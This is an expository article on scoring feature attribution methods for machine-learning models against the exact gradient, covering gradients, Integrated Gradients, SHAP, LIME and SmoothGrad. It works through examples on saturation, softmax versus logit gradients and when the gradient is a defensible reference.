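# Scoring feature attribution methods against exact gradients

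## Feature attributions and the need for a reference

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number for how much it mattered. The model is a function f that takes a list of n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and returns an output, which is its prediction for x. Each number in the list is an input feature, such as an applicant's income in a credit model or the brightness of one pixel in an image classifier. A classifier returns a score for every class, and whoever wants an explanation first picks one class, usually the one with the highest score, so f(x) below is always a single number. An attribution is a vector with one entry per feature, giving that feature's contribution to f(x).

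*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates the idea with a model that predicts that a patient has the flu. The attribution lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can use this list to decide whether to trust the prediction.

Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for producing such vectors, and two methods often give conflicting results for the same prediction. Trained networks do not come with a correct attribution to compare these results against, so evaluators often choose a reference attribution, treat it as correct, and score other methods by how closely they match it. A common choice is the model's exact gradient, meaning its true partial derivatives, not estimated by sampling or altered by special rules.

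### Seven attribution methods

The gradient of f at x has the entries

gᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ.

Entry i is the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes by a tiny amount and everything else stays put. Gradient × input multiplies each entry by the value of its feature:

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

In image networks the derivatives can swing sharply between two pictures that look identical to a person. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, respond by adding random noise to the input m times and averaging the gradients:

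aᵢ = (1/m) Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x + εₖ), where each εₖ is Gaussian noise.

Some versions average absolute values instead, which discards the signs.

Several other methods need a baseline b, an input that stands for "feature absent". For a picture this might be an all-black image. The reason for having one, according to Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, is that people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare it with what happens when the cause is missing. Their method, Integrated Gradients, moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance each feature has travelled:

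aᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt.

The entries add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. Occlusion is cruder. It sets one feature to its baseline value and records the drop in output:

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by bᵢ).

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Write v(S) for the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. Then

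aᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. In words: add the features one at a time in random order, note how much the output moves when feature i arrives, and average over all orders. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected output given the features in S. A simpler version, used below, sets the absent features to the baseline.

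LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, generates many altered copies of the input, asks the model for its output on each, and fits a simple linear model g to the results. It minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g).

Here z is an altered copy, z′ records which parts of the original input it keeps, π(z) gives more weight to copies close to x, and Ω penalises complicated explanations. The coefficients of g are the attribution. The altered copies and their weights make up the neighbourhood over which the attribution is meant to describe the model. With numerical data, users can also fit g to the feature values instead of z′, and this choice matters.

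The gradient, gradient × input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all use derivatives, so they require a differentiable model and access to its internals. LIME, occlusion and the standard form of SHAP need only the model's outputs for chosen inputs, so they also work on a model behind a web interface. (Some SHAP variants for neural networks do use derivatives.) These query-only methods usually need more computation. One backward pass through a network yields the whole gradient, and Sundararajan and colleagues report that Integrated Gradients takes 20 to 300 gradient computations. Exact Shapley values need the output for all 2ⁿ sets of features, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. In 2016, LIME took around ten minutes to explain one prediction of Inception, a large image classifier of the time.

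### One model, two exact answers

A model small enough to work out by hand already shows why the choice of reference is hard. Let

f(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃

at the input x = (0.1, 1, 3), with a baseline of zero for every feature. The output is 0.3 + 2 − 3 = −0.7, and the baseline output is 0.

The model is linear, so its gradient is (3, 2, −1) at every input. Gradient × input is (0.3, 2, −3). Integrated Gradients averages the gradient, which is constant here, and multiplies it by the input's difference from zero, so it also gives (0.3, 2, −3). The Shapley value of x₁ is the average change in output from adding x₁, over all orders of adding the features. Adding x₁ first changes the output from 0 to 0.3, and adding it last changes the output from −1 to −0.7. The change is 0.3 in every order, so the average is too. The same reasoning gives 2 and −3 for the other two features.

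| Method | Access to the model | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | derivatives | (3, 2, −1) |
| SmoothGrad (signed) | derivatives | (3, 2, −1) |
| LIME, fitted to feature values, no penalty | queries | (3, 2, −1) |
| Gradient × input | derivatives | (0.3, 2, −3) |
| Integrated Gradients | derivatives | (0.3, 2, −3) |
| Exact Shapley values | queries | (0.3, 2, −3) |
| Occlusion | queries | (0.3, 2, −3) |
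| LIME, features coded present or absent, no penalty | queries | (0.3, 2, −3) |

Both vectors are correct. The first gives the effect of a small change. Raising x₁ by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03, while raising x₃ by the same amount lowers it by only 0.01. The second accounts for the difference between the output and the baseline output. The output is −0.7 rather than 0 mainly because x₃ subtracted 3, while x₁ contributed almost nothing. Ordered by magnitude, the features are x₁, x₂, x₃ in the first vector and x₃, x₂, x₁ in the second. An evaluator who scored Integrated Gradients against the gradient on this input would conclude that its top feature is wrong, even though the method computed exactly what it is defined to compute.

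Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) make the same point with an investment example in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Their model predicts total capital after ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. An investor with one more dollar should put it in the second, which has the larger coefficient. But if the investor started with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for only $10,000.

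The literature does not agree on what "contribution" means, even for linear models. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, write that a linear model's parameters, which are its gradient, represent the features' contributions. Smilkov and colleagues say it makes sense to regard each feature's contribution as its parameter times its value.

The second vector also depends on the baseline. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. If the average input in the example were (0, 1, 1) instead of zero, the gradient would stay the same, but the SHAP values would be (0.3, 0, −2). The SHAP value for x₂ would be zero because x₂ would equal its average.

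The methods in the lower part of the table agree on linear models but can disagree on nonlinear ones. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of f(x) = min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path. Shapley values split the credit equally, because neither feature raises the output without the other. Both sets of attributions add up to the correct total of 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of them seems "somewhat subjective".

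### Why a trained network has no answer key

Feature attributions are harder to evaluate than classifiers. People can label test photographs and count how many a classifier gets right, but they can't label a photograph with the amount each pixel contributed to a particular network's output. They can draw a box around the object, but the network may be using something outside the box. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) says that an explanation depends on the internal logic of the particular trained network, which may rely on shortcuts far removed from human intuition.

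Knowing how the data were generated is not enough to determine the correct attribution either. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) describes a synthetic dataset with features A, B, C and D in which the true labels depend only on A and B. If C is correlated with A, and D with B, a model can learn to use C and D and still be very accurate. An attribution that correctly points to C and D would then score lower against a reference that lists A and B. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) therefore separates the truth about the data-generating process from the truth about the model. Most evaluations of attributions concern the model and aim to measure faithfulness, which is how accurately an attribution describes what the model does, whether or not people find it plausible.

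Removing features and observing the output is one way to test which features a model uses, but on natural data this means replacing each removed feature with another value, and the altered input may look unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of separated the artefacts of altering the data from a misbehaving model or a misbehaving attribution method. Smilkov and colleagues, lacking a ground truth, judged SmoothGrad by eye, partly on a random sample of 200 images. Judging by eye favours attributions that look sensible, even if the network does not behave sensibly.

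We know the three-term model above completely, but it still has two defensible attributions because there is no agreed definition of "contributed". Researchers who need a ground truth have to choose their own definition. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build synthetic data from which they can remove components cleanly, and define a component's true importance as the drop in output when it is removed. This is the occlusion formula, which would make (0.3, 2, −3) the correct answer in the linear example. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, argue for the gradient when the model is differentiable and the data continuous, which would make (3, 2, −1) correct.

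### Scoring methods against a reference

The lack of an answer key has produced a great many substitutes. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that found more than 400 evaluation metrics. Some are perturbation metrics, which change the input features, watch the model's output and need no reference attribution. Scoring against a reference works differently:

1. Choose the reference attribution. Suppose that it is the gradient, (3, 2, −1) in the linear example.
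2. Compute it for the same model, the same input and the same output that the candidate methods are explaining.
3. Apply an agreement measure, a formula that turns two attributions into one number. Gradient × input has the same sign as the reference on all three features but a different top feature, so a measure that counts signs would give it full marks and one that checks the top feature would give it none.
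4. Rescale the score. A random attribution picks the right top feature out of three a third of the time. That is the chance level of this measure, and a method that only reaches it has earned no credit. Rescaling can put chance at 0 and perfect agreement at 1.
5. Average over many inputs.
6. Rank the methods by their averages.

Evaluators often normalise attributions before comparing them. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark on image classifiers, takes the absolute value of every entry, then rescales each attribution so that its smallest entry becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. On the linear example, this would turn (0.3, 2, −3) into roughly (0, 0.63, 1). The result no longer shows that x₃ lowered the output or that x₁ made a small contribution. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which proposes a new attribution method for tabular data, instead divides the absolute values by their sum,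 which keeps their relative sizes but also loses the signs.

Researchers need scores to show that a new method like that one improves on existing ones, in this case gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME. Scores also help practitioners choose an explainer. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) worked mostly with perturbation metrics. They found that results on one dataset did not necessarily carry over to another, and that a method requiring more computation did not always beat a related one requiring less. They recommend running a benchmark for the specific use case. Agarwal and colleagues maintain public leaderboards to help practitioners choose, and they expect doctors and judges to be among the people who rely on the explanations.

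A poor score ought to matter most in auditing. Potyka and colleagues imagine a credit model that has learned to give everyone in one ethnic group a low score. Most members of the group also have low incomes, so a simple approximation can reproduce the model's outputs using income alone. The resulting attribution gives ethnicity no weight, and an auditor who trusted it would clear a discriminatory model.

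## Deciding whether the exact gradient is the right reference

The misleading attribution in the credit example came from an approximation that reproduced the model's outputs well. Potyka and colleagues conclude that matching a model's outputs near an input is too weak a test of faithfulness. They define faithfulness by how the output changes when a feature changes. They prove that the gradient meets this definition for differentiable models and continuous data, and in one precise sense it is the only attribution that does.

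### The case for the gradient

Their first definition concerns signs. Let f be the probability that a classifier gives to one class, and let a be an attribution at the input x. The attribution is *locally qualitatively faithful* if there is some distance ε > 0 such that, for every feature i, with the other features held fixed:

- if aᵢ > 0, raising xᵢ by less than ε raises the output, and lowering it by less than ε lowers the output;
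- if aᵢ < 0, the reverse holds.

The distance ε may differ from one input to the next. If the conditions hold for changes of any size, the attribution is globally faithful. The definition places no condition on features with a score of zero, so an attribution made entirely of zeros satisfies it. A stronger version fixes this by requiring that a feature with a zero score has no effect on the output within the distance ε.

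*Quantitative faithfulness* concerns sizes. Write h = (h₁, …, hₙ) for a change to the input and ‖h‖ for its length. The attribution must satisfy

f(x + h) = f(x) + Σ hᵢaᵢ + e(h), where e(h)/‖h‖ → 0 as h → 0.

The term e(h) is the error from using the attribution to predict the change in output. This error has to approach zero faster than the step does. Every attribution's error approaches zero as the step shrinks, because the true change and the predicted change both become tiny.

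Potyka and colleagues prove five propositions about a differentiable f:

1. The gradient is locally qualitatively faithful. If a partial derivative is positive, the output rises with that feature over at least a short distance.
2. If f is monotonic in every feature, meaning that it never switches between rising and falling, the gradient is globally qualitatively faithful. In logistic regression, for instance, each derivative is the feature's weight times a positive number, so its sign is right everywhere.
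3. No locally qualitatively faithful attribution contradicts the gradient's signs. A positive score never goes with a negative derivative, or a negative score with a positive one.
4. The gradient is the only locally quantitatively faithful attribution.
5. As the step shrinks, the gradient's error becomes negligible compared with the error of any other attribution.

The proof of Proposition 4 is short. Suppose that a is quantitatively faithful, and change only feature i, by an amount h. Subtracting f(x) from both sides and dividing by h gives

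[f(x with xᵢ + h) − f(x)] / h = aᵢ + e(h)/h.

As h shrinks, the left side tends to ∂f/∂xᵢ by the definition of a partial derivative, and e(h)/h tends to zero. So aᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, and the same argument works for every other feature. Conversely, the gradient satisfies the condition by the definition of differentiability.

Proposition 5 follows from the same idea. An attribution a that differs from the gradient g has an extra error of Σ hᵢ(gᵢ − aᵢ), which shrinks only in proportion to the step. The proposition needs a small repair, because it holds only for directions in which a and g predict different changes. For example, if they agree on feature 1 and differ on feature 2, changing feature 1 alone gives both the same error, however small the step.

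Proposition 3 is also less restrictive than it seems. The function σ(x³), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, increases everywhere, but its derivative at x = 0 is 0. A positive score at that point would correctly show that the function increases with x, but the gradient does not.

### An example with no globally correct score

Potyka and colleagues use an anomaly detector to illustrate the limits of any attribution. Its single feature x is an observation's deviation from the average, and its output is f(x) = σ(x²), so large deviations in either direction raise the output.

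At x = −0.5 the output is 0.56. Raising x to 0 lowers the output to 0.50, but raising x to 1 increases it to 0.73. No single score is right over the whole domain, because a positive score is wrong about the first change, a negative score is wrong about the second, and a score of zero wrongly implies that x has no effect. The same problem arises wherever low and high values are both dangerous, as with body weight or blood pressure in a model of health risk.

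The derivative of σ(x²) is 2xσ′(x²), which is negative for x < 0 and positive for x > 0. At x = −0.5 it is −0.246, and its sign correctly predicts whether the output rises or falls for any change in x smaller than 1, because the output only returns to 0.56 when x reaches 0.5. At x = −0.01 the sign is right only for changes smaller than 0.02. At x = 0 the derivative is 0, although a move in either direction raises the output, and no other score would be right there either.

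The same function illustrates what Proposition 5 guarantees. The table compares the gradient at x = −0.5 with an alternative score, the average slope between −0.5 and 0, which is −0.124.

| Increase in x | True change in output | Error using the gradient | Error using the average slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0024 | 0.00002 | 0.0012 |
| 0.1 | −0.0223 | 0.0024 | 0.0098 |
| 0.5 | −0.0622 | 0.0609 | 0 |

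Cutting the step from 0.1 to 0.01 divides the gradient's error by about 100 and the average slope's error by about 8. But at a step of 0.5, the average slope gives the exact change, while the gradient's estimate is about twice the true change.

### What the theorem takes for granted

Only the derivative satisfies the condition for quantitative faithfulness, because that condition is the definition of a derivative. The theorem settles the choice of reference for someone who wants to know about small changes. Anyone else can still disagree with the definition of faithfulness. Potyka and colleagues acknowledge that impact can be quantified in other ways, and they call it a "philosophical question" whether scores should represent local growth.

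Other definitions single out other methods. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives four sets of axioms, each satisfied only by Integrated Gradients within a certain class of methods. One set combines completeness, linearity, a symmetry condition, and the rule that a feature the model ignores gets zero attribution. Lundberg and Lee likewise characterise SHAP by three properties.

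These requirements conflict even in the earlier three-term linear model. Its gradient, (3, 2, −1), sums to 4, but the output differs from the baseline output by −0.7, so the gradient is not complete. Integrated Gradients is complete, but its score of 0.3 for x₁ would predict only a tenth of the true effect of a small increase in x₁.

Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. This may overstate the role of preference. An evaluator who knows what people will use the attributions for can often rule out one set of axioms as irrelevant to that use.

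### Saturation

The best-known objection to the gradient is an example from Sundararajan and colleagues. Their network has one feature and one ReLU, the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which is a standard building block of neural networks:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At the input x = 2, the function is flat, so the gradient is 0. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 averages the gradient along the straight path from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1.

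The output went from 0 to 1, and only x changed, so an attribution of 0 looks absurd. Sundararajan and colleagues state this intuition as an axiom called Sensitivity: if an input and its baseline differ in a single feature and have different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. The gradient violates this axiom, which they say makes gradients focus on irrelevant features in practice. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) describes saturation as the flattening of the output around the input, and points out that the plain gradient uses only the last point of the path from the baseline to the input.

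Defenders of the gradient can reply that a slope of zero correctly describes this model at x = 2. Any change smaller than 1 does not affect the output, so an attribution of 1 would mislead someone hoping to lower the output by reducing x slightly. The attribution of 1 also depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 1.5, Integrated Gradients would give 0 as well.

A derivative can also be zero at a turning point, as in the anomaly detector at x = 0. Potyka and colleagues note that the zero derivative does not show that x matters nearby, but also that a smooth model changes little close to such a point. Moving x from 0 to 0.1, for example, raises the detector's output from 0.5 to only 0.5025. They also argue that an average over a region can mislead by suggesting a steady rise or fall where there is none. They consider Sensitivity more important for discrete data and for models that are not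 smooth.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, make the converse objection, which is that complete methods can be useless for questions about small changes. With one feature, completeness alone fixes the attribution at f(x) − f(b). Consider three models that all output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 2:

- one rises steadily, so its slope at the input is ½;
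- one rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat, so its slope is 0;
- one rises to 2 at x = 1 and falls back to 1, so its slope is −1.

Every complete method assigns x an attribution of 1 in all three models, although a small increase in x raises the first model's output, leaves the second's unchanged and lowers the third's.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version for methods that are complete and linear, which include Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linear means that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. For rich classes of models such as neural networks, no rule that uses a feature's attribution from such a method to decide whether the output is sensitive to small changes in that feature beats random guessing in the worst case. The failure does not require contrived models. For the family axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a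 normal distribution, the sign of any complete and linear attribution at x = 1 disagrees with the sign of the derivative between a quarter and half of the time, for a certain range of baselines.

For larger changes, the gradient's advantage is less certain. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and moved individual features by up to 10% of their range in each direction. They tested whether attributions could predict which direction increased the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. On simple tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could outperform SHAP and Integrated Gradients. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, all five methods did about as well as guessing.

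Saturation also makes the reference attribution less useful for scoring. If its values are all zero, it can't rank features, and if they are all near zero, it ranks them by differences too small for most users to care about.

### Noisy gradients

In image networks, gradients often look like static, which Smilkov and colleagues treated as noise to average away. If they are right, the exact gradient is a poor standard for judging other methods. But if the static accurately describes the network, a method that removes it is less faithful, even if its pictures look clearer.

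Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, tested whether the static comes from the network itself. They trained networks with the same architecture and training settings but replaced ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with versions rounded to different degrees. They then measured how fine-grained each network's gradient images were, using a statistic that they call expected frequency:

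EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω,

where S(ω) is the strength of the pattern at spatial frequency ω. High frequencies correspond to abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. With ten random seeds per setting, on three image datasets (one of them at two resolutions), expected frequency rose on average as the rounded function approached a true ReLU.

Potyka and colleagues instead attribute unstable gradients to discrete data, since researchers often observed the instability after masking whole words or pixels. Discrete data cannot fully explain it, because Mehrpanah and colleagues changed the grain of the gradients without changing the data. But both explanations support the same defence of the gradient, that a faithful attribution must change abruptly when the model does. Potyka and colleagues would demand stable attributions only from stable models.

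This defence raises a problem for SmoothGrad. The average of the gradients at x + ε, over all noise ε, equals the gradient of the averaged function f̄(x) = E[f(x + ε)]. With enough samples, signed SmoothGrad therefore gives the exact gradient of a blurred model, not of the model people use. Mehrpanah and colleagues call such a blurred model a surrogate, and measure the resulting "explanation gap" by how much the expected frequency differs between the surrogate and the original.

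There is still something to be said for blurring. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) reads the success of smoothing methods as a sign that local averages may reveal meaningful directions more clearly than the gradient at one point. A small example supports that reading. Let

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x).

The function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) is a straight line with a ripple that never moves the output by more than 0.01. Its slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and 11. At x = 0 the gradient is 11. For an increase of 0.0001, this gradient predicts a change of 0.0011, which is almost exactly right. For an increase of 0.1, it predicts 1.1, but the true change is 0.095. SmoothGrad with a noise width of 0.01 would give a slope of almost exactly 1 and predict 0.1.

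Each slope is accurate for a different size of change, so the evaluator has to decide which size matters. If a model has several features with ripples like this one, their ranking by gradient depends largely on where each feature's value falls on its ripple. A method that recovered the underlying trend would score poorly against that ranking, and the low score would be fair only if the evaluator cared about changes of 0.0001.

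### Words, categories and step functions

Small changes have no meaning for some inputs. Suppose x is 1 if a review contains the word "excellent" and 0 if it does not. The functions f(x) = x and f(x) = x² give the same output for every possible review, and in both cases deleting the word lowers the output by 1. But at x = 1 the first has a derivative of 1 and the second a derivative of 2, and x¹⁰ would have a derivative of 10. The difference comes entirely from how these functions behave between 0 and 1, at values that no review can have.

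This undercuts implementation invariance, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues list among the gradient's merits. It requires that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs get identical attributions. Gradients satisfy it when "all inputs" includes every point in a continuous space, but not when the only real inputs are 0 and 1. Language models raise a similar difficulty because they represent each word as a vector of numbers. Software can differentiate with respect to those numbers, but a tiny step from one word's vector generally does not reach another word's.

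Potyka and colleagues therefore restrict their claim to continuous data and suggest LIME as a natural extension of the gradient to discrete features. They also class image pixels as discrete because pixels take integer values. That seems too strict for ordinary photographs. With 256 brightness levels, a change of one level is small, and the gradient may predict its effect well if the network is smooth enough.

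Decision trees have a related problem even when the data are continuous. A tree divides the input space into boxes and gives a constant output in each, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The zeros are correct for very small changes, but they do not distinguish a feature the tree relies on heavily from one it never uses.

### What a gradient tells someone about other inputs

With continuous data and a differentiable model, the gradient is exact at x. That does not mean that it says anything about the model's predictions elsewhere. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study what a person can deduce from an attribution when they know only the prediction, the attribution and the general type of model. They define an informative explanation in four steps:

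1. Start with the class F of all models that the person considers possible.
2. Let P be the models in F that make the same prediction at x as the true model f.
3. Let E be the models in P that also have the same explanation at x.
4. Draw a random sample S of n inputs, and compare the lists of predictions that models in P and models in E can produce on it.

The explanation is informative for samples of size n if, with positive probability, some list that P can produce is impossible for E:

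Pr(E|ₛ ⊊ P|ₛ) > 0,

where E|ₛ and P|ₛ are the two sets of possible lists. If E can produce every list that P can, with probability 1, the explanation is uninformative. A method counts as informative for F if, for every model and almost every x, its explanations are informative once the sample is large enough.

An explanation meets this low bar if it restricts predictions in even a tiny region around x. Excluding some models is not enough. For a shallow decision tree, a gradient of zero excludes trees with a boundary exactly at x, but a tree with the boundary moved slightly can make the same predictions on any finite sample. Faithfulness is not enough either, because an "explanation" that only repeats f(x) is perfectly faithful but adds nothing to the prediction.

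Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative if F contains all differentiable functions. They start with any model q that makes the same prediction as f at x, and with n random inputs. With probability 1 none of the inputs equals x, so some small ball around x contains none of them. They then construct a third model that equals f in the inner half of the ball, equals q outside the ball, and joins the two smoothly in between. This model has f's gradient at x and q's predictions on the whole sample. Since this works for any such q, knowing the gradient doesn't rule out any list of predictions on the sample.

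Limiting how steep the models may be does not help. One can change the slope of q at x by adding a ripple (1/k) sin(k · d), where d is the change in output that the desired slope correction would produce. The ripple fades out before the nearest sampled input. Increasing k makes the ripple as small as one likes without changing its slope at x. The function x + 0.01 sin(1000x) works the same way. Günther and colleagues also prove that gradients are informative for linear functions but uninformative for differentiable functions that stay within a small distance of a linear one.

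What does help is limiting the curvature as well. If the gradient can change by at most β per unit of distance, then

|f(x + h) − f(x) − Σ hᵢgᵢ| ≤ (β/2)‖h‖².

A bound on curvature rules out shallow ripples with steep slopes, because such ripples have to bend sharply. Together, the gradient and this bound confine the output to a band around a straight line, and the band is narrow near x. Gradients are therefore informative for functions with bounded slopes and curvature, and also for polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients.

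The anomaly detector shows how much it helps to know a bound on curvature. Its curvature never exceeds 0.5, and its gradient at x = −0.5 is −0.246. Someone who knows both facts can guarantee that the gradient's sign is right for any change smaller than 0.246/0.25 ≈ 0.98, close to the true limit of 1. Without the curvature bound, they could not guarantee this for a change of any fixed size.

The theorem shows a problem with the result that Bilodeau and colleagues prove in the gradient's favour. They state that the gradient always separates sensitive from insensitive features for small enough changes, and they choose one distance δ for the whole class of models. No single δ works for all differentiable functions. As functions of z, a constant and K(z − x)² both have zero gradient at x, but for any fixed δ, a large enough K lets the second function vary by any chosen amount within δ of x. The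 claim holds if δ can depend on the model.

The negative result holds even for someone who has the gradients at any finite number of inputs. But it gives no reason to switch to SHAP, which Günther and colleagues show to be uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Their framework covers tabular data, and they consider informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

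Günther and colleagues show that gradients also become informative if they are known to be stable around the particular input. Unlike the person in the theorem, an evaluator has the model, so they can test for this stability by recomputing the gradient at nearby points or by changing features and observing the output.

### A decision rule

The exact gradient is a defensible reference when the answer to all four of these questions is yes.

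1. *Do the users want to know how the output responds to small changes?* They might be asking which measurement error would alter a prediction most, or how to nudge an input towards a different output. Ancona and colleagues give adversarial perturbations, minimal changes meant to disrupt a network's output, as an application. If the users want to know why the output differs from a baseline output, the reference should be an attribution that uses that baseline.
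2. *Can each feature change by a small amount?* Temperature and income can. For words and categories, the effect of a deletion or a substitution is a better reference.
3. *Is the model differentiable, at least almost everywhere, with slopes that are not zero almost everywhere?* Networks with smooth activation functions qualify, and ReLU networks usually do. Decision trees and ensembles of trees do not.
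4. *Does the gradient predict the effects of changes of the size that users care about?* The evaluator picks that size for each feature, say h, and compares hgᵢ with f(x with xᵢ + h) − f(x) on a sample of inputs, for increases and decreases.

The anomaly detector at x = −0.5 passes the fourth test for h = 0.1, where the gradient predicts a change of −0.025 and the true change is −0.022. It fails for h = 0.5, where the gradient predicts −0.123 and the true change is −0.062. When a model fails this test, the measured changes can serve as the reference. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend querying the model repeatedly once the task is well defined. Measuring both directions takes two extra queries per feature for each input, which comes to 40 queries for a credit model with 20 features but 200,000 for an image with 100,000 pixels.

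The credit audit fails on the second question. Ethnicity, the feature that mattered most in Potyka and colleagues' example, is categorical, so their theorem does not cover it. An auditor would do better to switch the applicant's recorded ethnicity, leave everything else unchanged and compare the two scores.

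## Computing the reference gradient

If the gradient passes these four tests, computing it usually takes one call to a software library. But one model and one input can have several exact gradients, depending on which output the evaluator differentiates, the units of the features, and how the evaluator combines several derivatives into one number per pixel or word. Some software also returns vectors that look like gradients but aren't.

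### Logit or probability

Most classifiers compute a raw score for each class, the logit, and turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σₖ exp(zₖ).

Papers differ on whether to explain the logit or the probability. Sarpong and Commey take f to be the logit, Potyka and colleagues take it to be the probability, and Nielsen and colleagues use the word "gradient" for both.

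Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out how the two gradients are related. Raising class c's own logit changes p_c at the rate p_c(1 − p_c), and raising another class's logit zₖ changes it at the rate −p_c pₖ. The chain rule then gives

∇p_c = p_c(1 − p_c)∇z_c − Σ p_c pₖ∇zₖ (over k ≠ c) = p_c(∇z_c − Σ pₖ∇zₖ),

where the last sum includes class c. That sum is the average of all the logit gradients, weighted by probability. A feature therefore raises the probability of c only if it raises c's logit by more than this average.

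Suppose that a classifier of cats, dogs and cars has two features, the amount of fur (x₁) and the pointedness of the ears (x₂).

| Class | Probability | Slope of logit in x₁ | Slope of logit in x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.6 | 4 | 1 |
| Dog | 0.3 | 4 | −1 |
| Car | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient of the cat logit is (4, 1), which puts fur first. The weighted average of the three logit gradients is (3.6, 0.3), so the gradient of the cat probability is 0.6 × (0.4, 0.7) = (0.24, 0.42), which puts ears first. Fur raises the cat and dog logits equally, so it raises the cat probability only by making the car less likely, and the car was already unlikely. The two gradients can even differ in sign. If the dog logit's slope in x₁ were 8, more fur would still raise the cat logit but lower the cat probability.

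The same algebra applies to Grad-CAM, which builds coarse heatmaps from gradients at a late layer of an image network. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that the Grad-CAM heatmap for a class's probability is a weighted sum of differences between that class's logit heatmap and those of the other classes. The subtraction removes regions that belong to another class.

Logits have a more basic problem. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged, because exp(g(x)) cancels in the softmax, but adds ∇g to every logit gradient. With g(x) = −4x₁, the gradient of the cat logit becomes (0, 1), so fur appears not to matter even though the classifier makes the same predictions. Lerma and Lucas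 add that two training runs could produce two networks that differ in this way.

Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that logit gradients in ordinary networks look meaningful because the logits also contain an implicit model of what the inputs in each class look like. When they trained networks to bring this model closer to the data, the gradients became more structured and explanatory, and pushing it further away had the opposite effect. So a logit gradient may reflect something real about a network without showing how it chooses between classes.

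Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated an experiment that separates the two. They altered photographs for nine pre-trained networks, moving each pixel value by at most 0.003 in the direction of a gradient's sign. Following the logit gradient raised the logit. Two other directions raised the probability and the accuracy. One was the gradient of the chosen class's logit minus that of its strongest rival, and the other was a "weighted contrast" with all the other classes:

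∇z_c − Σ [pₖ / (1 − p_c)] ∇zₖ, over k ≠ c.

The weighted contrast is the probability gradient divided by p_c(1 − p_c), so the two rank the features identically. The weighted contrast is also the exact gradient of the log-odds, log(p_c / (1 − p_c)).

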